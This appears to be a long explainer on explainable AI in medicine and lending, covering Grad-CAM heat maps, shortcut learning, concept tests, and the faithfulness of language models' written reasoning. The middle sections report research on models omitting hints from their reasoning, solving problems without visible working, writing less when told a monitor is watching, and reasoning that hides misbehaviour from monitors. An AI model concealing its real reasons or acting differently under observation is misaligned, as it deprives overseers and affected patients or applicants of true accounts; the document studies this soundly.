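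Most methods for images produce a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours in the important areas, because a list of the four most important pixels would be useless. The most common method is Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations, and 20 of them used Grad-CAM.

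### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Later layers detect more complicated patterns on coarser grids, and the layers after the last convolutional one usually lose information about location. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because it detects the most complicated patterns while keeping some information about where they appear.

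1. The software runs the image through the network and keeps the last convolutional layer's feature maps, A¹, A² and so on.
2. For the finding in question, such as pneumonia, it computes the slope of the score y with respect to every cell. The average slope over a map becomes that map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
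4. It replaces negative totals with zero, which gives L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, blending between cells, and lays it over the X-ray in colour.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps of four cells each. The slopes for map 1 are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, so its weight is their average, 0.5. Map 2 has a negative weight, −0.4, because its pattern lowers the score.

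| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.4 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

### Where, but not what or why

A Grad-CAM map shows roughly which parts of an image raised the network's score for a finding, and for some networks the map's relationship to the score is exact. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that if a network computes the score as a weighted sum of the averages of its final feature maps, the cells of the full map add up to the score, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

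Discarding the negatives breaks that link. In the example, the cells total 1.0 before the cut and 2.6 after it, and an area that counted against the finding looks the same as one that made no difference. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negatives because they probably belong to other objects in the picture. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but less for an X-ray, where a doctor might want to know what counted against pneumonia.

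Enlarging the grid also makes the map look more precise than it is. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network has a final grid of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, but its value can depend on a much wider area of the image.

The heat map also does not show which feature of the highlighted area affected the decision. Suppose a network reports a collapsed lung and the map highlights the upper chest. The network may have responded to the edge of the collapsed lung or to the tube that doctors had already inserted to treat it, and the map could look the same in both cases. *Mask of Truth* cites tubes as a known shortcut for this diagnosis, meaning a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit. Their map located the cat in a photograph but did not make clear why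 the network had chosen "tiger cat", so they multiplied it by a finer, pixel-level map, which highlighted the stripes. Fine detail in a hazy patch of lung may be harder to recognise than stripes.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

The usual test of a medical heat map is whether it highlights the area a radiologist would outline as diseased. Researchers mostly use two measures. The hit rate is the share of findings for which the map's brightest point lies inside the radiologist's outline. To calculate intersection over union (IoU), researchers keep only the region of the map above some brightness, then divide the area where it overlaps the outlined area by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match has an IoU of 1.

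The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods tested, but on average its overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was about a quarter worse than the human benchmark, and its hit rate was 29% worse. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places at once.

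The network could classify a finding accurately even when the heat map located it poorly. It recognised support devices, such as tubes and wires, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on them only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not determine whether the network or the heat-map method caused the mismatch.

The newest comparison, from November 2026, reuses the Stanford outlines and adds two sites. Chapagai and colleagues used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates each patch to the others. These are the Grad-CAM hit rates.

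| X-rays and findings | Convolutional network | Transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 520 findings that radiologists also located | 57.5% | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| Stanford, all 827 outlined findings | 54.1% | 36.8% | not measured |
| NIH, 191 findings | 48.7% | 18.8% | not measured |
| Hanoi, 1,243 findings | 32.7% | 22.4% | not measured |

The gap to radiologists remains, but these figures do not show that it has widened since 2021. Saporta and colleagues combined 30 networks and counted only findings that the networks had detected, which makes the task easier. The transformer's low scores may also be partly due to Grad-CAM, which has to be adapted for transformers.

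A high hit rate can mean little if a finding always appears in about the same place. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time on the NIH images, but the heart's position barely varies. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested for this by drawing a box around the hot area of each map, then moving it to a random position, to the centre of the image, or a set distance away. If the moved box scores as well as the original, the map has not located anything. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box passed a lenient overlap test every time. Grad-CAM's original boxes reliably outscored the moved ones on two to four of the seven other NIH findings, depending on the network and the overlap measure. On the Stanford images, they did so for two of eight findings by one measure and three of ten by another. Radiologists did so for four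 to seven of seven or eight findings.

Radiologists do not agree perfectly either. *CheXthought* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.60 between the areas different readers marked on the same X-ray, so it would be unfair to expect a map to score close to 1. Results can be much better on other kinds of scan. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a hit rate of 91% on 912 images. A tumour on a CT slice probably stands out more than a faint shadow on an X-ray, where the ribs, heart and lungs overlap.

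All these studies measure agreement with a radiologist, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that if a network relies on a lesion's surroundings, a faithful map will miss the lesion's outline and score badly. This can happen with real data. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a set of brain scans in which tumour type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour.

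Qiu's own method shows the opposite error. It multiplies the network's map by a separate map of how unusual each area looks compared with 1,000 other X-rays. This gave better overlap than Grad-CAM on the NIH images. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the score changed, the method was the least faithful of the three tested. A developer who picks a heat-map method for its overlap could therefore choose one that matches the disease better but is less faithful to the network.

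### A shortcut that heat maps exposed

Heat maps have been more useful for catching networks that rely on irrelevant parts of an image. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their first dataset took its positive images from an online collection, which partly consisted of figures cropped from publications, and its negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated positive images from negative ones perfectly. They built a second dataset from Spanish hospitals, in which the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.70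 to 0.76 on images from the other dataset.

The heat maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, added arrows, and the edges of the image. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues then checked whether the networks used these marks. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, and compared the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size. Giving the positive image the negative image's marker cut its log-odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, far more than random patches did. The network still strongly predicted COVID-19, so the marker accounted for only part of its prediction. The swap makes this case convincing, because a heat map alone can only suggest which mark to test.

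The method works best for shortcuts that are confined to one spot and look out of place. *Mask of Truth* shows that heat maps can reveal a network's use of pacemakers to detect enlarged hearts, but warns that they may miss a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. Coarse maps can also miss small objects. In an older study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are clinically relevant. Finer maps for the same network also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

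### Heat maps that looked right when the network was wrong

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a sensible-looking map indicates a correct answer. In the Hanoi X-rays, which five radiologists had labelled by consensus, their convolutional network reported 1,160 findings, of which 656 were wrong. For each finding, they divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. A value of 1 means the heat is spread evenly. The median was around 1.6 for both correct and wrong findings at all three sites, and fewer than 3% of findings scored below 1.

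The network's confidence was a better guide to which findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi findings reduced the share that were wrong from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half whose heat was most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%, and on the NIH data the same rule raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%. A hospital that had tuned this check on NIH data would therefore have kept the findings with less concentrated heat, which were wrong more often in Hanoi.

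They attribute a confident false alarm to something in the chest that resembles the disease, so the heat falls there. This seems right, but heat on the chest is a very loose standard for a plausible map. A radiologist might notice heat on the wrong part of the lung, and Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps.

### Similar past cases

Software can show the doctor earlier patients whose scans the network treats as similar, instead of colouring in the image. The simplest version stores the network's internal values for each past image and retrieves the images whose values are closest to those of the new one. The diagnoses of these patients give the doctor information that a heat map cannot. If the network reports pneumonia but four of the five nearest patients turned out to have heart failure, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt the result.

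Retrieval needs no retraining, but it does need an archive of scans with confirmed diagnoses that the hospital is allowed to show staff. It fails when images match for an irrelevant reason, such as coming from the same portable scanner, because the matches do not show which similarity they were based on. The network also may not have used those patients' scans to reach its score.

Prototype networks deal with that last problem by making the comparison part of the calculation. They score an image by how closely its parts resemble stored examples of each finding. In one design that Qiu describes, the software replaces each example with the nearest patch from a real training image after every round of training. The developer has to train a new model, and the examples are only as reliable as their labels. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Qiu cites a radiologist who reviewed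 about 700 images from the NIH collection and one other, and found the labels considerably less reliable than their documentation stated, so a prototype of pneumonia could come from a patient who never had it.

### Named visual concepts

A doctor may want to know whether the network used a particular feature, such as a chest tube. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) can address this without retraining the network. Someone collects one set of images with tubes and one without, and the software finds the direction in the network's internal values that best separates the two sets. It then takes images of a condition, such as collapsed lung, and calculates the share for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for that condition. A share near 100% suggests that tubes push the network towards this diagnosis, which a heatmap highlighting the upper chest could not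 establish.

Most of the work is in collecting examples for every concept. That usually takes much less work than building a concept bottleneck model, which needs concept labels for its training cases. Two studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review found that clinicians preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones for clinical relevance.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. If most of the example images with tubes came from intensive care, the direction learned from them might represent very sick patients instead of tubes. TCAV also reports only the share of images in a group whose score rises along that direction, so it does not show how much a tube mattered for one patient.

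### Generated images that change one feature

Image generators allow a more direct test, in which researchers change one thing in the scan and run the network again. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, which makes them counterfactuals.

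Newer tools follow written instructions. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing generators to add a requested finding to a real X-ray. It needed no further training and takes under two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Checking the output took more work. Two radiologists read 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared 89% to 99% of the time when requested, but emphysema and lung nodules appeared only 76% and 70% of the time, so the researchers dropped those two.

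They then added single findings to normal X-rays and ran four existing diagnostic models on the edited images. In every model, adding one finding changed the scores for others. In the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass still raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Part of what the models learned seems to be that a patient with one abnormality is likely to have others.

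But some of those rises may have been correct readings, because the radiologists also saw an enlarged heart that nobody had requested in many of the edited images. For most other findings, they saw one in 35% to 50% of the images, and for fluid in the lungs, in 92%. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the generator may make changes that are too subtle for a person to see but that a network might still detect. A possible control, similar to DeGrave and colleagues' random patches, is to have the generator redraw the X-ray without adding a finding. If the scores still change, the redrawing is at least partly responsible.

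## Explaining decisions made by language models

The networks that read X-rays produce a score, which other software has to explain. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text, can write reasons along with its answer.

Hospitals, insurers and banks now use language models to support decisions, usually with a person reviewing the output before it takes effect. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare in January 2026 to search medical evidence and draft documents such as discharge summaries, and Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital were among the first to adopt it. The same month, Anthropic released tools that compare a treatment request with the insurer's coverage rules and the patient's record, then propose a decision for the insurer's staff to review. Goldman Sachs disclosed in February that it was building agents on Anthropic's models for trade accounting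 and for vetting new clients. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where such agents may work.

In lending, language models mostly prepare material for a decision, for example by extracting income from payslips or drafting the memo that a credit officer signs. Public examples of a language model making the final credit decision are hard to find, but a memo it drafts can determine the decision if the officer reads nothing else.

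### Written reasoning as a list of premises

Suppose a lender gives a language model the file of the refused applicant from the small credit network. The model writes that the applicant uses 90% of the available credit, has a poor payment record and has a fairly low income, and then recommends refusal. Its response looks much like a list of decision premises followed by a conclusion. Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

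The model's written reasoning may contain all, some or none of the real premises, depending on how the model uses that text. A language model generates one word or part of a word at a time, and each calculation takes in everything written so far, including the model's own reasoning. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, which an attribution computed afterwards cannot. But the applicant's file is also still in the input, and the network can carry information from the file to the answer through its layers without writing any of it down.

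One way to test whether a language model's written reasoning affects its answer is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others, and larger models tended to depend less on the reasoning. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the decision is not based on that reasoning.

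Explanations that a user requests after the answer are weaker evidence, because the decision is already in the model's input when it generates them. Many commercial services also show a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, so a doctor or loan officer may be reading a summary of the model's own account of its decision.

### Adding a hint and counting how often the reasoning mentions it

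Researchers mainly test a language model's written reasoning by editing its input, as they do with X-rays. They add a hint or change one fact about the patient or applicant. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint or the changed fact.

In a hypothetical test, a lender takes 400 applications that its language model recommended approving and adds a line to each file saying that the branch manager has doubts about the applicant. It then runs the same files with a neutral line instead, because language models often give different answers to the same question.

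| Outcome | Files |
|---|---|
| Approved originally | 400 |
| Refused after the manager's remark | 100 |
| Refused after a neutral line | 20 |
| Of the 100 refused after the remark, reasoning mentions it | 40 |
| Of those 40, reasoning gives it as a reason | 24 |

About 20 of the 100 refusals would probably have happened without the remark, so it caused roughly 80. The remark appeared as a reason in the model's reasoning in 24 cases, or 30% of the 80. Counting every mention would raise the figure to 50%, but would include cases where the reasoning contains the manager's doubts along with a statement that they will be ignored. If the lender wrote its adverse action notices from this reasoning, around 56 of the notices would probably breach Regulation B by leaving out something that changed the decision.

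Changing an attribute works in much the same way. A hospital could change a patient's insurer and leave the symptoms alone, and a bank could change an applicant's first name. Some attributes, such as a patient's age, ought to affect the answer, so a researcher has to decide beforehand which changes in the answer would be wrong. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the totals. If 15 approvals become refusals and 15 refusals become approvals, the approval rate stays the same, but 30 people have received a different decision.

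Random variation makes individual cases hard to judge. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's test data and code with a method called cross-fit filtering, which makes the estimates less sensitive to cases where this variation obscures the effect. Cross-fitting usually means selecting the affected cases with one set of runs and measuring them with another, so that the same chance result doesn't influence both steps.

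OpenAI scores a model's reasoning by how much it reveals to a monitor, typically a second language model that reads it. The measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

A good result on this test applies only to the influences the testers tried. A model's explanations might mention every planted remark but omit the applicant's postcode, even when the postcode affected the decision.

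### From unmentioned hints to unwritten reasoning

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, provided the first well-known evidence that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In one experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then began choosing "A" when it was wrong. Biases of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

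Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. By 2025, developers were training models to reason at length before answering, and Anthropic repeated the test on two of them. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not necessarily more complete.

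Safety researchers instead used written reasoning to catch models planning to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described this approach as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. Monitoring has to meet a lower standard than explanation, because a monitor may need only one incriminating sentence, whereas a refused applicant is entitled to all the principal reasons.

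The fragility has since become clearer. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained when instructed to, and that training after the initial stage made them worse at it. This was reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning would struggle to hide anything in it. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text generated by other models can both increase this control. It also found that models get better at solving problems without writing anything down as they get better at predicting text. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

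The AI Security Institute reached a similar view in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, and the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier.

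A recommendation based on a few dozen facts about a borrower is probably much easier to reach than the answer to a 40-minute competition problem. A current model could therefore plausibly reach it without writing any reasoning, in which case it would not need whatever reasoning it did write. This does not show that models leave out their reasons when they assess loans. The institute tested models on mathematics, and its separate finding that newer models are better at omitting specified content applies to models explicitly told to do so. According to 凤凰网, the institute gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

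*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, in which the company acknowledges that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI also found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A bank that tells its model to explain its decisions for the regulator should check whether the instruction changes what the model writes.

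Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less revealing, and monitoring improved in all three. In models that had not been degraded in this way, it also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. This is encouraging, although text can predict a decision perfectly without giving the reason for it. For example, "This applicant is too risky" predicts a refusal very well but doesn't explain why the model judged the applicant risky.

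### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also trace the model's calculation instead of relying on what it writes. In the small credit network, for example, hidden unit h1 (heavy borrowing with missed payments) adds 0.42 to the refused applicant's risk, and h2 (borrowing out of proportion to income) adds 0.20. A developer can test this account by switching off each unit in turn. Switching off h1 lowers the risk from 0.72 to 0.30, so the applicant gets the loan, while switching off h2 lowers it only to 0.52, which is still a refusal.

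In a language model, a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things, so its value has no clear meaning. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the model's internal values as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of pregnancy, and another to high blood pressure. As in the small network, a feature's influence on the next is its value multiplied by a weight. Researchers then trace the largest influences from the question to the answer to draw a diagram of how the model reached that answer.

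In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain under the right ribs, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances". The diagram traced this answer through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question had not mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The model had therefore used pre-eclampsia to reach its original answer without writing it down.

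They also traced what happened when a user suggested the answer to a calculation that the model could not compute internally. The model worked backwards from the user's number and chose an intermediate result that would lead to it, but its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. A hint test can show that a suggestion changed the answer, and this trace also showed how the suggestion changed it.

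The researchers said their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable substitute they built from the features predicted the same next word as the original network only about half the time. To make the diagram for a particular prompt match the original network's output, they had to include correction terms that no one can interpret. Interpreting one diagram took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a hospital record can run to many thousands of words.

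Rudin's objection to imitations applies here, since a substitute that disagrees with the original half the time could easily reach the same answer in a different way. The best protection against this error is to suppress features in the original model, because that tests the claim on the network that made the decision. For now, tracing looks more useful for investigating a suspicious pattern than for explaining each of a bank's refusals.

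### What an account must show to count as an explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that accurate predictions and sensible reasons, even together, are not enough to count as an explanation. The paper is about using language models to explain why people decide as they do, which is slightly different from a model's account of its own output, but the argument applies fairly well to both.

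Wang separates predicting a decision, producing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two by guessing what someone will choose and then writing a persuasive story about the choice. Nothing in the story would have to be true of how the person decided. To earn credit for an explanation, Wang proposes, an account should meet four requirements:

- It specifies what it is meant to be right about, such as which information the person used or what rule they followed.
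- The evidence for it rules out weaker rivals, especially a narrator who knows the outcome and makes up reasons to fit.
- The evidence suits the claim. Eye movements can help to test a claim about attention, while changing the reference point of a gamble can test one about fear of losses.
- It claims no more than the tests covered, in terms of task, population and level of analysis.

Suppose a lender claims that missed payments led its language model to recommend refusing an applicant. To test whether a model that did not make the decision could give equally plausible reasons, the lender could give a second model the file and the decision and ask it to write reasons. If a reviewer cannot tell the two sets of reasons apart, their plausibility is no evidence that either set is true. Changing the file to show no missed payments and running the original model again would provide better evidence.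 The result would hold only for that version of the model and that kind of loan, and the lender would need to repeat the test after an update.

Some people reply that humans are no better at explaining their decisions. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often misreport what influenced them, and in one experiment many people gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had not chosen. Wang answers that this is why psychologists check such reports rather than treat them as direct access to causes. The comparison is still some reason not to hold models to a higher standard than loan officers, since nobody plants remarks in an officer's files to see which ones the officer admits to. But a lender can easily run a model on the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, which it could never do with an officer, so it seems reasonable to expect this test of models.

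Wang sets no numerical thresholds, because the right measure depends on the claim. This is sensible for a science of human decisions, but it leaves a bank or hospital without a pass mark.

### Deriving the decision from stated premises

The hint test and tracing are both attempts to recover the premises after the model has answered. The alternative is to fix the premises first and derive the decision from them using ordinary logic. *VERDICT*, a system that researchers at Stanford and other institutions presented in September 2026, does this to decide whether a patient meets a clinical trial's written entry criteria.

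The study describing it, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), defines an accountable decision-maker as one that takes a specification y, a case x and a set of policies Π, and returns four things:

DECIDE(y, x, Π) = (d, γ, ρ, δ)

Here d is the decision and γ is the logical derivation that led to it. The assumptions, ρ, are values the decision relies on that neither the case nor the policies establish. The pivotal conditions, δ, are those that would reverse the decision if they changed. This definition is narrower than Bovens's because it includes no forum, but it would give a forum much more to examine than a paragraph of reasons would.

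This example uses an invented patient to illustrate the steps. The trial requires stage IV cancer, a kidney function score of at least 60, no hepatitis B, and weekly clinic visits.

| Criterion | What the record contains | Status | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage IV cancer | stage III | observed | stage III |
| Kidney function at least 60 | 72 | observed | 72 |
| No hepatitis B | nothing | imputed, because hospital policy treats unrecorded diagnoses as absent | absent |
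| Able to attend weekly | nothing | unresolved, because no policy covers it | none |

A language model translates the trial's criteria into logical conditions and fills in this table from the patient's record, but plays no further part in the decision. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, finds that stage III contradicts the first criterion, so the patient is ineligible. A second solver finds the smallest change that would reverse the result, which is progression to stage IV. The patient would then be eligible, assuming they could attend every week. Finally, a language model explains these results to the clinician in sentences.

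Unresolved criteria count in the patient's favour, because the solver checks only whether some value would make the patient eligible. This design reflects a judgement that wrongly excluding a patient is worse than wrongly including one. That makes sense when a clinician will check the result, but a lender using the same design might want unresolved criteria to count against the applicant.

The researchers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the whole decision. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of eligible patients a system finds with how often it is right when it calls someone eligible. A perfect score is 1.

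| Test set and underlying model | VERDICT | Best system using only a language model |
|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, 552 pairs: GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| SIGIR: GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SIGIR: GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| TREC, 363 pairs: GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| TREC: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| TREC: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT was the most accurate every time, but on the SIGIR set its lead shrank as the underlying model got stronger. All six models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and its lead might disappear with those. The TREC results are more trustworthy than the SIGIR results because people judged the TREC cases, while a panel of GPT-5 judges supplied most of the SIGIR labels.

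The stronger argument for VERDICT is that the other systems broke rules and gave reasons that did not determine their decisions. The researchers gave two of these systems an explicit policy for missing information. Even when the software had already applied the policy to each criterion, the final decisions followed it only 71% to 81% of the time. Simply putting the rules in the prompt sometimes made things worse.

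They then reversed the logic of the hint test. For each patient a system had rejected, they edited the record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer held, then ran the system again. If those were the real and complete reasons, the patient should have become eligible. Only 26.6% to 65.0% did, depending on the system. Asking one system to list the changes needed for eligibility raised its rate from 48.9% to 57.7%.

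These figures probably make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. A language model made the edits, and a clinician who audited a sample found only about 80% of them valid. A patient may also fail two criteria when the system names only one, so the stated reason is true but incomplete. A patient who spent months correcting that one problem would still be turned away.

VERDICT scores 100% on this test by construction, but only if it starts from the completed table. The guarantee does not cover the original record, because a language model still has to read it. The researchers traced all 59 TREC cases in which VERDICT with GPT-5-mini disagreed with the official judgment. In 31, it had filled in missing information differently from the benchmark. Only 10, or 2.8% of all 363 decisions, came from misreading the text. However, both test sets use synthetic patient records, and the SIGIR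 ones are unusually short. Real hospital files contain repetitions and contradictions, so the error rate on them could be considerably higher.

A clinician who sees "stage III" beside a link to the wrong line of the record can spot the mistake. Missed facts are more dangerous. If the patient's hepatitis B appears only in a scanned letter that the model overlooks, the system follows hospital policy and enters "absent", and the solver then derives a wrong answer by valid steps. The table marks the value as imputed, so the clinician knows where to look, but someone still has to open the record. The researchers warn that a formal derivation may look authoritative enough to discourage people from checking. One clinician preferred VERDICT's rationales to those of a competing system in 13 of 16 comparisons and rated the other three as ties. This suggests that the rationales are clear, but it doesn't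 show that clinicians would catch an extraction error. Testing whether written reasoning improves decisions requires separate experiments, such as one that gave it to radiologists.

The design also needs written criteria. A lender has some, such as a minimum income or an automatic refusal after bankruptcy, and could derive refusals based on them in the same way. It has no written rule for how likely an applicant is to default, which is why it trained a model on past borrowers. VERDICT could treat the model's score as another fact in the table, but the score would still need its own explanation.

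## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation of a deep model's score can misdescribe the model, so someone should test it before a lender or hospital relies on it. In a bank, this job usually falls to a model validator, who tests models that colleagues have built. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight had not checked whether explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests whether it is plausible rather than whether it is faithful.

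The five checks below start with the cheapest. Each can expose a bad explanation, but none can prove that an explanation is good.

### Repeat the calculation

The validator runs the same method on the same case perhaps 20 times, each with a different random seed, and counts how often the leading reasons change. If they change often, the reasons in a notice depend partly on chance. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* warns that LIME's rankings for the same patient can differ between runs, especially when some diagnoses are much rarer than others.

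Repeating an explanation method on the same input and comparing the results catches only random error. Integrated gradients passes automatically because it involves no random sampling. A program that printed "missed payments" for every applicant would also pass, even though it never examined the model.

### Change the case slightly

Next, the validator makes a change that should not matter, such as adding $10 to an applicant's income, and confirms that the score hardly moves. If the explanation still changes a lot, it is probably unreliable.

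The validator has to compare any change with the random variation found in the first check. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped people's ages into bands and measured how much the attribution for age changed. LIME appeared to be less affected than SHAP. But LIME's attributions for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's, so the noise may have hidden a real effect.

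An explanation can also change between similar inputs because the model itself behaves differently on them. Suppose an applicant to the small credit network has utilisation of 0.9 and income of 0.4. With missed payments of 0.09, the risk is 0.30 and its slope for missed payments is 0. At 0.11, the risk is 0.306 and the slope is 0.6, because h1 has switched on. Both slopes are correct, so a method that reported the same slope for both cases would be wrong about at least one. *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that nobody can judge stability from the model alone. A validator therefore needs to check stability for each combination of model and method.

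### Remove the inputs ranked highest

If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, replacing the top-ranked ones should change the model's score quickly. The validator replaces inputs one at a time in ranked order, records the score after each step, and compares the result with replacing them in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran this test on 30 series of sales figures. Replacing inputs in the order of their attributions changed the forecast much faster than replacing them at random. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, starting from a blank input and restoring the highest-ranked parts first, and the attributions again did better than random order.

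The result depends heavily on the replacement values. When the refused applicant's inputs are ranked by Shapley value, utilisation comes first against applicant A but last against applicant B, and missed payments rank above income in both cases. The table starts from the refused applicant's risk of 0.72 and gives the risk after replacing one input and then two.

| Order of removal | Replacing with A's values | Replacing with B's values |
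|---|---|---|
| Ranking measured against A | 0.16, then 0.10 | 0.62, then 0.26 |
| Ranking measured against B | 0.30, then 0.22 | 0.30, then 0.10 |
| Average of all possible orders | 0.37, then 0.16 | 0.48, then 0.27 |

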